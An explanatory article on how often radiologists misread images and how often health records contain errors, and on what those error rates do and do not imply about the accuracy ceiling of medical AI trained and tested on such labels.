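# Error rates in radiograph reading and electronic health records, and the limits they set on medical AI

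## What clinical training data are and what a ceiling would mean

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from clinical data to do tasks such as reading X-ray images or predicting which patients will deteriorate. Most of the data come from ordinary care. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, write a report on each examination to help a colleague treat the patient. Nurses and doctors fill in the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's notes, results, orders, codes and event times. Researchers later collect the images, reports and records into datasets and train models on them, a use few of the original writers had in mind.

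Both sources contain mistakes. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, estimates that 3 to 5 percent of the studies radiologists report contain errors, and research on many kinds of record entry has found error rates between about 3 and 10 percent. One could argue that if 3 to 10 percent of the source data are wrong, AI built on them cannot get past 90 to 97 percent. Whether that follows depends on what happens to a mistake between the patient and the dataset, and on what the 90 to 97 percent is supposed to measure.

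### One radiograph, from exposure to test set

A man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. He has a small pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. A radiographer takes a chest radiograph, and the machine sends it to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Even at this stage, the image may be filed under another patient's name, or the man may be too ill to sit up, which makes the air harder to see. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) includes a report in which the radiologist describes an earlier collection of air and fluid as "not as well evaluated on this not fully upright film".

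A radiologist then opens the image, usually with a short note on why the doctor ordered it and any earlier images for comparison. The radiologist may overlook the thin line at the edge of the lung, or notice it but mistake it for a fold of skin. Brady describes the reading as an opinion, reached by weighing evidence and heavily influenced by what the radiologist knows about the patient.

The next step is the report, which many radiologists dictate to speech-recognition software. If the software drops the word "no" and nobody notices, the written report means the opposite of what the radiologist said. Radiologists also leave things out on purpose, because they are answering a colleague's question rather than listing everything in the image. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) argues that even labels extracted flawlessly from reports would be a problem for AI, since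 the reports are often incomplete descriptions of the images. In *Separating the art of medicine from artificial intelligence*, the radiologist Harvey compares report writing to extreme data compression that turns about two megabytes of image into a few bytes of text.

The finished report goes into the EHR while the image stays in the archive, so anyone building a dataset has to join them again. Johnson and colleagues did this for 377,110 chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, using the hospital's radiology information system, the software that tracks examinations and their reports. A wrong link would attach one patient's findings to another patient's image. The team also altered the images slightly, blacking out text that might identify a patient and converting the files to a compressed format with fewer shades of grey.

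The usual kind of training requires turning the report's prose into a short list of answers. Johnson and colleagues ran two rule-based programs over the reports. One was the labeller from *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a similar collection from Stanford Hospital. The programs looked for 14 categories, including pneumothorax, and marked each as positive, negative or uncertain. They left a category blank if they found no mention of it, and whoever trains a model has to decide what a blank means. The programs read the "impression", the radiologist's short summary, and used the longer "findings" section only if a report had no impression. So if the man's radiologist described the pneumothorax under findings but left it out of the impression, the programs would miss it.

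Labelling software can also misread negation. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report on a lymphoma patient whose radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The software labelled the image as pneumonia. They also point out that most such programs label the whole examination, so a side view that doesn't show the abnormality gets the same label as the frontal view. Some newer projects use a language model instead. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) used one to sort the findings in reports into 12 candidate labels, as a starting point for radiologists' own evaluation.

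Finally, the researchers divide the cases into a training set, a validation set and a test set. During training, the model makes a prediction for each image in the training set, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) explains that the labels determine the direction of those adjustments, and for that reason cites the 3 to 5 percent figure as a cause for concern. The developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set, which contains cases that are new to the model, to calculate the final score. A wrong label in the training set shifts the model in the wrong direction, while one in the test set distorts the score without changing the model.

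Checks along the way do not always catch the mistake. To test the labelling programs, a radiologist on the Boston team labelled 687 reports by hand, using only the text. If the man's own radiologist had missed the pneumothorax, this check would have confirmed that the software had read the report correctly, but the label would still have been wrong about the man. According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), radiologists labelled the images in the Stanford test set of 500 studies without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a majority vote decided each label. This removes the original report as a source of error, but it also removes information that a radiologist in a hospital would normally have.

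### One blood glucose value

Numbers reach the EHR in fewer steps. For example, a nurse pricks a patient's finger and the meter shows a blood glucose of 3.6 millimoles per litre. *Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals typically count anything under 4.0 as hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. If the meter isn't connected to the EHR, somebody has to copy the figure. In *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019) studied an intensive care unit where staff copied readings into both a paper log and the electronic record.

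The nurse may swap two digits, so that 3.6 becomes 6.3. The value may be right but the time wrong, which matters if someone gave insulin between the actual and recorded times. The nurse may also enter the result in the wrong patient's file, or never enter it. *What We Should Consider in Point of Care Blood Glucose Test* describes a hospital whose EHR had several menus for recording the same measurement, which made it hard for doctors to follow a patient's consecutive values.

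Suppose a researcher wants a model that predicts hypoglycaemia, and labels every value under 4.0 "hypoglycaemia present". The 6.3 is then labelled "absent", which is wrong. Another researcher might use the same 6.3 as one of many inputs to a model that predicts how long the patient will stay in hospital. The label, length of stay, can then be correct even though the input is false. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of error label noise and the second feature noise in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*. The argument about ceilings mostly concerns label noise, though records contain plenty of both.

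### The terms, with 1,000 invented radiographs

An invented example helps define the terms. A hospital has 1,000 chest radiographs, one per patient. 100 of the patients have a pneumothorax, and a careful enough reader could see it on all 100 of their radiographs. The other 900 patients do not have one. In their reports, the radiologists miss the pneumothorax in 30 of the 100 and describe one that is not there in 10 of the 900, so 40 reports, or 4 percent, are wrong. Software then turns the reports into labels without adding errors.

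| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The answer attached to a training or test case | "Pneumothorax present" |
| Reference standard | The answer against which researchers score a reader or a model, which may itself be wrong | A CT scan on the same day |
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased cases that a reader or model calls positive | The reports find 70 of 100, or 70 percent |
| Specificity | The share of healthy cases that a reader or model calls negative | The reports clear 890 of 900, or 98.9 percent |
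| Prevalence | The share of all cases that truly have the finding | 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent |
| Discrepancy | A difference between a report and a later reading or outcome, whether or not anyone was at fault | The report describes clear lungs; a CT scan the next day shows a pneumothorax |
| Error | A discrepancy in which the first reading or entry is wrong against a stated standard | Three radiologists look at the first image again and agree that the air was visible |

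Machine learning researchers often write "ground truth" where the table has "reference standard". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask them to stop, because "ground truth" suggests certainty and the label may be uncertain. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define the reference standard in *STARD 2015*, a guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. They reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that is free of error. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists some possible reference standards: tissue examined under a microscope, a follow-up examination, a different kind of scan, or what later happened to the patient.

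Discrepancies and errors are hard to tell apart in practice. Brady accepts a working definition of error as an interpretation that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers, and adds that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion. In the table's example, the lung may even have collapsed overnight, after a correct report. But a label in a dataset can be wrong even when the radiologist was not at fault. If the air was there when the radiographer took the picture, the label "absent" is wrong, even if most good radiologists would have missed it too. A count of errors by this definition can therefore be lower than the number of wrong labels.

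### Two ceilings

The error rates have different denominators. The radiology figure is a percentage of examinations. The 3.2 to 8.1 percent that Hazara and colleagues cite from earlier research is a percentage of glucose values, and other studies of records use dictated words or database fields. Even a single set of mistakes gives very different rates. The 40 mistakes in the invented set affect 4 percent of examinations. If every examination carries 14 labels and the other 13 are all correct, the same 40 mistakes affect 40 of 14,000 labels, or 0.3 percent. Among the patients who have a pneumothorax, the reports are wrong for 30 percent. Subtracting these rates from 100 would put the supposed cap on AI at 96, 99.7 or 70 percent, depending on the denominator.

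Suppose the denominator is settled, and it is examinations. The claim that AI stops at 96 percent can still mean two things.

One kind of ceiling, the training ceiling, means that a model cannot be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Harvey holds a version of this view, doubting that anyone can train an AI to be better than humans on data of the same low quality that humans produce. *Deep neural network to locate and segment brain tumors* calls it a "widely held belief" that a model is only as good as its training data. If there is a training ceiling, a model trained on the invented hospital's labels will give the true answer for at most 96 percent of new patients.

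For that to happen, the model would have to repeat the radiologists' mistakes on patients it wasn't trained on. It might do so if the 30 missed cases mostly have a very thin rim of air, because it can then learn to answer "absent" when the rim is thin. But if the radiologists missed those cases for reasons that leave no trace in the image, such as a phone ringing in the reading room, the model would have no pattern to copy. The error rate alone therefore cannot establish a training ceiling, because the ceiling also depends on how the model learns from mistaken labels.

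The other meaning is the measurement ceiling, the highest score a perfect model can get when the test labels contain errors. A model that is never wrong would disagree with the 40 incorrect labels among the hospital's 1,000, so it would score 96 percent. A worse model that reproduced all 40 mistakes would score 100 percent. Correcting those labels would raise the perfect model's score to 100 percent without any change to the model.

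The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *Label Convergence*, a study of software that finds objects in photographs, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) use the term "label convergence" for the highest performance that any model can reach when the test annotations contradict one another. In *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, Kooi (2022) reasons that when human readers label medical images, variation within and between those readers limits the score. Kooi suggests that it may be time to stop development once a model matches one reader's labels about as well as a second reader does. That is sensible advice about the score, but it doesn't establish whether the model or one of the two readers is closest to the truth about the patient.

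### Disease that the image does not show

In the invented set, a careful enough reader could find every pneumothorax, but many diseases leave fewer visible signs. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) discusses inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. A small patch inside the spongy part of the jawbone may not appear on an ordinary dental radiograph. Two specialists can read that image without making a mistake, record no disease, and still be wrong about the tooth. If researchers use the specialists' reading as the label, the model's score measures agreement with a reader of the image and is a poor guide to how much disease the model would find.

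A better test, such as a CT scan, can supply a correct label, but the radiograph may still not contain the answer. Kooi gives the example of a benign and a malignant nodule that produce the same image. No model that receives only the image can tell them apart, even if its labels are correct. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* uses "limit of predictability" for the point beyond which perfectly accurate inference is impossible. A different scan, a blood test or the patient's history might move this limit, but having more radiologists read the same image would not.

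A label can also name a diagnosis that the image alone does not establish. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, but *CheXpert* includes it among its 14 categories and applies the label to images that suggest it. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* similarly warns that a model may over-diagnose COVID-19 if it learns to equate the infection with the hazy patches it leaves on a chest CT, since those patches also have other causes.

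Nobody can say in advance exactly how much information an image contains. Kooi notes that a machine could perhaps detect breast cancers that people cannot see on the scan, and concludes that the upper limit for a model is typically unknown. When a report omits a disease that the patient turns out to have had, the report alone does not show whether the reader missed something visible or there was nothing in the image to see.

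## How often radiologists misread images

In most studies of radiologists' errors, the reference standard is another radiologist's opinion of the same image. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) gives error rates of 13 to 90 percent in academic settings, depending on the experimental conditions and the definition of error. Other researchers have found rates of about 4 percent, and one team found 0.1 percent. Radiologists differ in skill, but hardly by that much. Most of the spread comes from which images the researchers chose and how they decided that a report was wrong.

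### Tuberculosis films and the first counts

The early counts of misreadings were a by-product of a study comparing X-ray techniques for mass tuberculosis screening in the United States, which a board of three chest specialists and two radiologists began in 1944. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes the results from a Veterans' Administration institution, where technicians took four kinds of chest film of about 1,200 people. The five experts read each set independently, and two to three months after finishing, they reread the full-size celluloid films.

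The five experts disagreed so much that it was hard to compare the types of film. On the full-size films, which doctors usually took as the standard, one expert saw signs of tuberculosis in 50 of 1,256 cases and another in 100, with the other three in between. On his first reading of these films, one expert missed 22 percent of those he called positive on his second. He also missed between 24 and 30 percent of his positive cases on the three cheaper kinds of film. Since he was nearly as inconsistent when he reread the full-size films, these misses were not good evidence that the cheaper films were worse.

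Yerushalmy concluded that the comparison needed a standard reader as well as a standard film, and there was no obvious way to choose one. He worked around this by counting a person as positive if at least three of the five experts said so, which left 61 cases. By that measure, readers missed 10 percent of the cases on each of the three cheaper films. The images were also difficult to read. Francis Weber, the head of the federal Tuberculosis Control Division, stressed in the same journal issue that the lesions were subtle and small, as most lesions in mass screening are.

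Henry Garland, a California radiologist, published a follow-up in 1949 and studied reading errors for another decade. By 1959 he was reporting that experienced radiologists missed disease in about 30 percent of the chest films that showed it, saw disease in about 2 percent of those that did not, and disagreed with their own earlier readings about 20 percent of the time.

Later accounts of this work differ. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the period, reports that readers disagreed with one another 30 percent of the time and with their own earlier readings 20 percent of the time. Waite and colleagues describe a 33 percent error rate on films that contained an abnormality, measured against a consensus of experts. *Let us talk about mistakes* (2024) describes a single 1959 study of 5,000 chest radiographs, with discrepancy rates of 30 and 21 percent.

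For the 1947 films, "30 percent of cases" only makes sense as a share of the films that somebody had judged abnormal, not of all films. No reader called more than 100 of the 1,256 films positive, so even two readers who never picked the same film would have differed on at most 200, or 16 percent. Of the later versions, Waite and colleagues' is closest to Garland's own summary.

### Thirty percent of abnormal films, 4 percent of all films

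The 3 to 5 percent error rate that Brady gives for daily work comes from Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist who has written about missed diagnoses since the 1970s. It is based on samples of ordinary work. University of Texas researchers, for example, reviewed readings from six community hospitals and found a mean error rate of 4.4 percent. A trial of RADPEER, a scheme in which radiologists score their colleagues' reports, covered more than 20,000 examinations and found a rate of 3 to 3.5 percent. Berlin also gives an average of 30 percent for retrospective studies, in which researchers mostly gathered images they already knew were abnormal and counted how many the radiologists had missed.

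The same radiologists can produce both figures, as those in the invented hospital do: they miss 30 percent of the abnormal radiographs but make errors on only 4 percent of all 1,000. The general formula for the rate across all examinations is:

error rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The invented hospital's overall error rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.011, or about 4 percent. Garland did the same calculation in 1959 for 100 films, 10 of them abnormal. A reader who misses three of the 10 abnormal films and sees disease in two of the 90 normal ones has an error rate of 5 percent if all the films are counted, or 30 percent if only the abnormal ones are.

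The table keeps the invented radiologists exactly as they are and changes only the number of abnormal radiographs.

| Abnormal radiographs in 1,000 | Missed | False alarms | Errors as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 1.4 percent |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 4 percent |
| 500 | 150 | 6 | 15.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30 percent |

Most of the errors in the top row, which resembles screening, are false alarms, while nearly all of those further down are misses. An error rate from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another with a different mix of patients. Brady repeats an estimate that radiologists make 40 million errors a year worldwide, which is 4 percent of a billion examinations. The estimate depends on the world's examinations resembling those in a few mostly American studies.

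Counting errors against all films rather than only abnormal ones probably explains only part of the gap between 4 and 30 percent. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, classified the reports from two Dutch hospitals and found that 30.5 percent described an abnormality at the general hospital and 49.4 percent at the cancer centre. If 300 of 1,000 films are abnormal and radiologists miss 30 percent of them, the misses alone come to 9 percent of all films, about twice the usual daily error rate of 4 percent.

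Something else must be keeping the daily figure down. Ordinary abnormal films may be easier than the ones researchers collect, because many show large abnormalities or disease that the radiologist already knows about. Colleagues who check each other's reports may also overlook the same things or let some mistakes pass. The first explanation would mean that radiologists do better than 70 percent in daily work, and the second that the 4 percent is too low. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

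### When experienced readers disagree

Some researchers measure how often good readers differ, without judging who is right. In *Variation between experienced observers in the interpretation of accident and emergency radiographs* (Robinson, 1999), three experienced radiologists independently read 402 emergency examinations (205 of bones, 100 of the chest and 97 of the abdomen). They had the clinical details from the request cards. They classified each examination as normal, abnormal in a way that mattered to the patient's current problem, or abnormal in a way that did not.

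All three readers chose the same category for 74 percent of the bone examinations, 61 percent of the chest examinations and 51 percent of the abdominal ones. Serious disagreements, in which at least one reader chose "normal" and another saw a relevant abnormality, occurred in 10 to 12 percent of examinations for each body part. Brady gives 5 to 9 percent for the same study, but that is the rate of disagreement between two readers. The figures are compatible because three readers have more chances to disagree than two.

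Robinson estimates that each reader made errors in 3 to 6 percent of examinations. This should be lower than the rate at which the three readers disagreed. If two are right and one is wrong in every disagreement, then 10 to 12 disagreements per 100 examinations mean 10 to 12 wrong readings among three people, or 3 to 4 each. The majority won't always be right, so this is only a rough check on Robinson's estimate.

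Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital found far more disagreement in 2010. As Brady describes it, three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. A colleague had originally reported 30 of the scans, and the rereader had reported the other 30. The new reading differed in a major way from the colleague's report in 26 percent of cases and from the rereader's own report in 32 percent. With so few scans, the gap between 26 and 32 percent could easily be due to chance. The 32 percent is hard to attribute to a few weak radiologists, because the rereaders were experienced and were disagreeing with their own earlier reports.

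One likely reason this figure is so much higher than Robinson's is that a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis shows many organs in many slices. Its report contains far more statements than a verdict of normal or abnormal on a wrist, and a major difference in any one of them makes the whole examination discrepant.

Disagreement sets a minimum error rate even if nobody knows the right answer, because two contradictory readings can't both be correct. If radiologists contradict their own earlier reports on 32 percent of scans, at least 16 percent of all the readings, old and new together, contain a mistake, assuming the differences were real contradictions and not matters of emphasis. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because two readers may agree when both have overlooked the same tumour.

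### Which differences count, and who decides

When trainees report scans overnight, a senior radiologist checks their reports soon afterwards, which provides a convenient source of data on errors. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 overnight CT and MRI examinations from three weeks in 2022 at Nottingham University Hospitals in England. Eleven residents (doctors training in radiology) wrote the provisional reports, and 48 consultants reviewed them the next morning. The consultants changed something in 144 reports, or 14.5 percent.

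Dean and colleagues found differences in 14.5 percent of the examinations, but they classed 88 of the 144 differences as minor, meaning that these would not have altered immediate treatment. Another 38 could have altered it but were unlikely to cause lasting harm, and 18 were major. So 5.6 percent of the examinations had a difference that might have changed the patient's care, and 1.8 percent had a major one. The team followed up the discrepant cases for two years and found no documented harm to any patient, which they attributed partly to the morning check.

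*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,250 on-call CT scans at a hospital in Pondicherry, India. The final report differed from the trainee's in 14 percent of cases, and the difference was clinically significant in 6 percent of all cases. The study also used RADPEER scores, which separate understandable misses from those a radiologist should usually catch. Only 41 scans, or 3.3 percent, had a significant difference of the second kind. A later paper could cite any of these three figures as "the error rate". Studies of new software also have to decide which errors to count. In an evaluation of MAIRA-X, a model that drafts chest radiograph reports, the rate of *critical* errors in the original human reports was 3.0 percent.

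At the Pondicherry hospital, the discrepancy rate fell with experience, from 18 percent among first-year trainees to 7 percent among third-years. At the Nottingham hospital, it showed no clear relation to seniority and was 14.4 percent even in the most senior group. Dean and colleagues suggest that senior trainees may take on harder scans and commit to a definite reading more often. The Pondicherry trend may be real, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the discrepancies listed by year add up to 152, while the paper gives a total of 175 elsewhere.

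The body part scanned made a bigger difference in Nottingham. Consultants changed 21.6 percent of reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis, compared with 11.7 percent for the head and 5.4 percent for blood vessels. A hospital that scans many heads will therefore look better than one that scans many abdomens, even if its trainees are no better.

Both studies used the senior radiologist's final report as the reference standard. The Nottingham consultants could see the resident's version, which may have inclined them to agree with it, and they may have made mistakes of their own. A more specialised reviewer tends to find more to correct. In a 2007 study that Brady cites, specialists in brain imaging reread CT and MRI scans that general radiologists had reported. They recorded major discrepancies in 13 percent of the scans and minor ones in a further 21 percent.

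*Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* (2026) shows the same pattern among first readers. Experts reviewed 243 chest CT reports and judged the advice on managing lung nodules wrong or missing in 24 of them, or 10 percent. They found no such errors in the 46 reports by specialist chest radiologists. The rate was 9 percent for the hospital's other radiologists and 15 percent for those at outside companies. Some of the gap may exist because the reviewers and the specialists think alike, but it is probably too large for that to be the only reason.

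What reviewers know also affects what they find on an image. In 1993 a University of Arizona team re-examined the earlier mammograms of women in whom a later mammogram had revealed a breast cancer too small to feel. According to Brady, reviewers who did not know the outcome identified signs of cancer on 41 percent of the earlier images, while reviewers who knew what the later mammogram had shown did so on 75 percent. The higher figure is a poor guide to what a competent radiologist would have noticed at the time, though a lawyer might use it to argue that the first radiologist was careless. The lower figure is a fairer basis for judging the first radiologist, but both figures cover only women who turned out to have cancer, so neither measures how often radiologists err across all mammograms.

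Knowing the patient's symptoms had a smaller effect in one experiment that Brady lists. Five experienced radiologists read a mix of normal and abnormal radiographs without clinical information, then read them again with it five months later. Their mean accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent.

### Why one large study found only 0.1 percent

The lowest figure comes from the study with the most images. Topff and colleagues took 25,104 chest radiographs that radiologists at the two Dutch hospitals had already reported. A commercial AI program analysed each image, and a second program extracted the findings from the report. The system flagged 5,289 cases (21.1 percent) in which the image seemed to show something that the report left out.

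Nearly all of those flags were false alarms. Some were mistakes by the image software, and others appeared because the radiologist had written something general, such as "known extensive disease", without listing every finding. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed all 5,289 in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and kept 47. Radiologists at the hospitals confirmed 35 of them as clinically relevant misses: 25 lung nodules or masses, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung). Thirty-five of 25,104 is 0.14 percent, which the paper rounds to 0.1.

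This count includes only missed findings that the software flagged and both reviewers confirmed. Nobody rechecked the 19,815 radiographs without a flag, so the count omits anything that both the radiologist and the software overlooked. The software searched for only seven kinds of finding, and it could not catch a nodule that the radiologist had described but wrongly called harmless. The researchers did not set out to count false alarms in the reports, and they excluded films taken at the bedside, where patients are often too ill to stand. A miss also counted only if it could have affected the patient's outcome.

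So the 0.1 percent is a minimum for one type of error, and it doesn't contradict the 4 percent. Topff and colleagues compare it with the results of two earlier projects that used AI to look for missed findings in chest radiographs reported as normal. One found relevant abnormalities in 2.4 percent of 4,208 radiographs, and the other found clinically important ones in 11.3 percent of 2,407. Topff and colleagues attribute their lower figure mostly to including all reports, normal or not, and to using a stricter standard for relevance.

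### What this means for training labels

Most of these researchers were studying patient safety or radiologists' performance. Someone building a dataset needs to know how many labels are wrong, and the published error rates can be too high or too low as estimates of that number.

The trainees' 14 percent overestimates label errors if the dataset contains only final reports, because the senior radiologists have already corrected those differences. Many of the other discrepancies do not affect the labels. Of the 24 faulty lung nodule reports, 20 gave wrong or missing advice about what to do next, and only four failed to mention a nodule. So although 10 percent of the 243 reports were faulty, a label for whether a nodule is present would be wrong in only 2 percent.

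Rates that count only serious errors underestimate how often labels are wrong. If a patient has a tiny pneumothorax that needs no treatment, the label "absent" is still wrong. Hindsight is less of a problem when checking labels than in court, because a label can be false without the radiologist being at fault.

The 4 percent error rate from daily practice is the closest estimate of the share of wrong answers in an ordinary collection of reports, provided the colleagues who did the checking caught most of the mistakes. But it doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. In the invented hospital, 920 radiographs are labeled "absent", and 30 of those labels (3.3 percent) are wrong. Only 80 are labeled "present", and 10 of those labels (12.5 percent) are wrong. The labels therefore miss 30 of the 100 radiographs that actually show the finding. When a finding is rare, the overall error rate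 can be low even if many of the positive cases are missed.

A developer would therefore most need the sensitivity and specificity of final reports for each finding, measured against an answer that does not come from the report itself. Few studies provide these figures. Topff and colleagues cite an evaluation by Plesner and others that comes fairly close. It found that radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3 percent for abnormal chest radiographs, similar to what Garland found in the 1950s. But that figure covers abnormalities in general, and some findings are surely easier to detect than others. Reports from the two Dutch hospitals mentioned a pneumothorax in 390 cases, and the AI-assisted review added only six. Even if the reports missed several times that many, the miss rate would be well below the 30 percent in the invented example.

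It also matters which cases radiologists miss, since a model can only copy mistakes that follow a pattern in the image. All six of the missed pneumothoraces in the Dutch study were small pockets of air at the top of the lung, less than 3 centimetres across, which is the kind of pattern a model could learn. But size alone does not explain other misses. In the same study, 13 of the 25 missed nodules measured a centimetre or more, and in a 1999 study of lung cancers missed on chest radiographs, also in Brady's list, the median diameter was 16 millimetres.

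## Why misreading has not gone away

A radiologist sees only a small part of a chest film sharply at any moment, so they have to move their eyes around the image to find a faint lesion. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments that tracked these movements. In one, radiologists detected lung nodules best within 3.5 degrees of where they were looking, a circle somewhat narrower than a fist at arm's length. In another, the detection rate halved when the nodule was 5 degrees away.

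### How a reader misses something visible

The psychologists and radiologists who began this work, led by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, used the recordings to identify where a reading had failed. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it and quickly move on. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the nodule for longer, or comes back to it, and still doesn't report it. With the small pneumothorax described earlier, the radiologist might never look at the top of the lung, might glance at the thin line without registering it, or might study the line and decide it is a fold of skin.

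*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that a look counted if it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, and that the cut-off between recognition and decision errors was 600 milliseconds. By this measure, about 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent recognition errors and 45 percent decision errors. The exact split is uncertain, since *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the three as about equally common in studies of bones, breasts and lungs. Looking time is also only an indirect sign of what the radiologist was thinking.

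Radiologists can look straight at something and still miss it. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them did not report it, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Radiologists objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas cancer is always a possibility. Wu and Wolfe agree, but describe a later experiment in which people without medical training missed over 30 percent of targets they knew they were looking for, because the targets belonged to broad categories such as "animals".

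Most studies of error don't use eye tracking and simply classify errors as perceptual or cognitive. Brady attributes 60 to 80 percent of radiologists' errors to perception, meaning that the reader did not notice a visible abnormality. In the rest, the reader noticed the abnormality but misunderstood it. This seems to conflict with the eye-tracking results, in which decision errors were the largest group. But someone who reviews a report months later can see only that it doesn't mention a nodule, and will probably call that a perceptual error, when eye tracking might have shown that the radiologist studied the nodule and dismissed it. Some of the 60 to 80 percent are therefore likely to be misjudgements.

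Some of these misses follow patterns that a model could copy. A nodule that one radiologist studied and dismissed probably looked harmless, and other radiologists may dismiss similar ones. Search errors can follow a pattern too, because experts learn which parts of an image they can skip. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26 percent of the lung tissue on CT scans, but that part contained 75 percent of the nodules. This search is efficient, but the other nodules are where radiologists seldom look.

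### Late diagnoses at an Army hospital

The most detailed breakdown of errors, *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014), comes from a US Army medical centre. It covers 656 examinations from 2002 to 2010 in which a radiologist's error delayed the diagnosis. Some examinations involved more than one error, and the total was 1,269. Brady lists the main types.

| Type of error | What happened | Share of errors |
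|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist did not report a visible abnormality | 42 percent |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22 percent |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw the abnormality but gave the wrong cause | 9 percent |
| Outside the area of interest | The abnormality was visible away from the part under examination | 7 percent |
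| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too much on an earlier report | 6 percent |
| Earlier images not consulted | The radiologist did not compare the new images with old ones | 5 percent |
| Poor clinical history | The information about the patient was wrong or incomplete | 2 percent |
| Communication | A correct report did not reach the referring doctor | 0.08 percent |

Under-reading, satisfaction of search and abnormalities outside the area of interest add up to 71 percent, which fits Brady's range for perceptual errors. But these cases all began with a late diagnosis, and someone eventually found the mistake in each, so they are a poor guide to how often radiologists report disease that isn't there.

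"Satisfaction of search" is a misleading name, because most experiments contradict the idea, held by radiologists in the 1960s, that a reader who finds one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews these experiments. In the first test, radiologists spent as long on chest films with several abnormalities as on films with one. A later team did find shorter searches, but it allowed at most 30 seconds per film, and the readers ran out of time on more than 80 percent of trials.

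One alternative explanation for missing a second abnormality is that finding the first primes the reader to look for similar ones. Another is that keeping the first in mind uses up attention. Laboratory searches support the attention theory, because people missed fewer second targets when the first was removed from the screen. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the theories explains all the results. Whatever the cause, a film with one obvious abnormality is more likely to have another wrongly labelled "absent", and a model could learn that pattern.

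Mistakes also carry over from one examination to the next. According to Health Imaging's *Delayed diagnoses in radiology unrecognized due to multiple errors*, the correct diagnosis came an average of 251 days after the first error, and radiologists missed it again on later examinations in 30 percent of the cases. A dataset that includes all of such a patient's images would repeat the wrong label, and comparing the labels would not expose the mistake because they would agree.

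### Fatigue, interruptions and bigger examinations

Radiologists read slightly less accurately when tired. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before and once after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The morning shortfall from a perfect score was therefore more than three-quarters as large as the evening one. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that, in eye tracking on some of the images, tired readers took longer to first look at a fracture.

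Studies of real shifts are less consistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. But in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected emergency reports no more often at night than during the day. That hospital limited shifts to 12 hours, and its night staff handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day. Workload may therefore matter as much as the time of day. Brady cites evidence that error rates in body CT rise substantially once a radiologist reads more than 20 cases in a day.

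Bettina Siewert, a radiologist in Boston, explains in *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that a reader interrupted halfway through a CT scan may forget where they stopped and never look at the rest.

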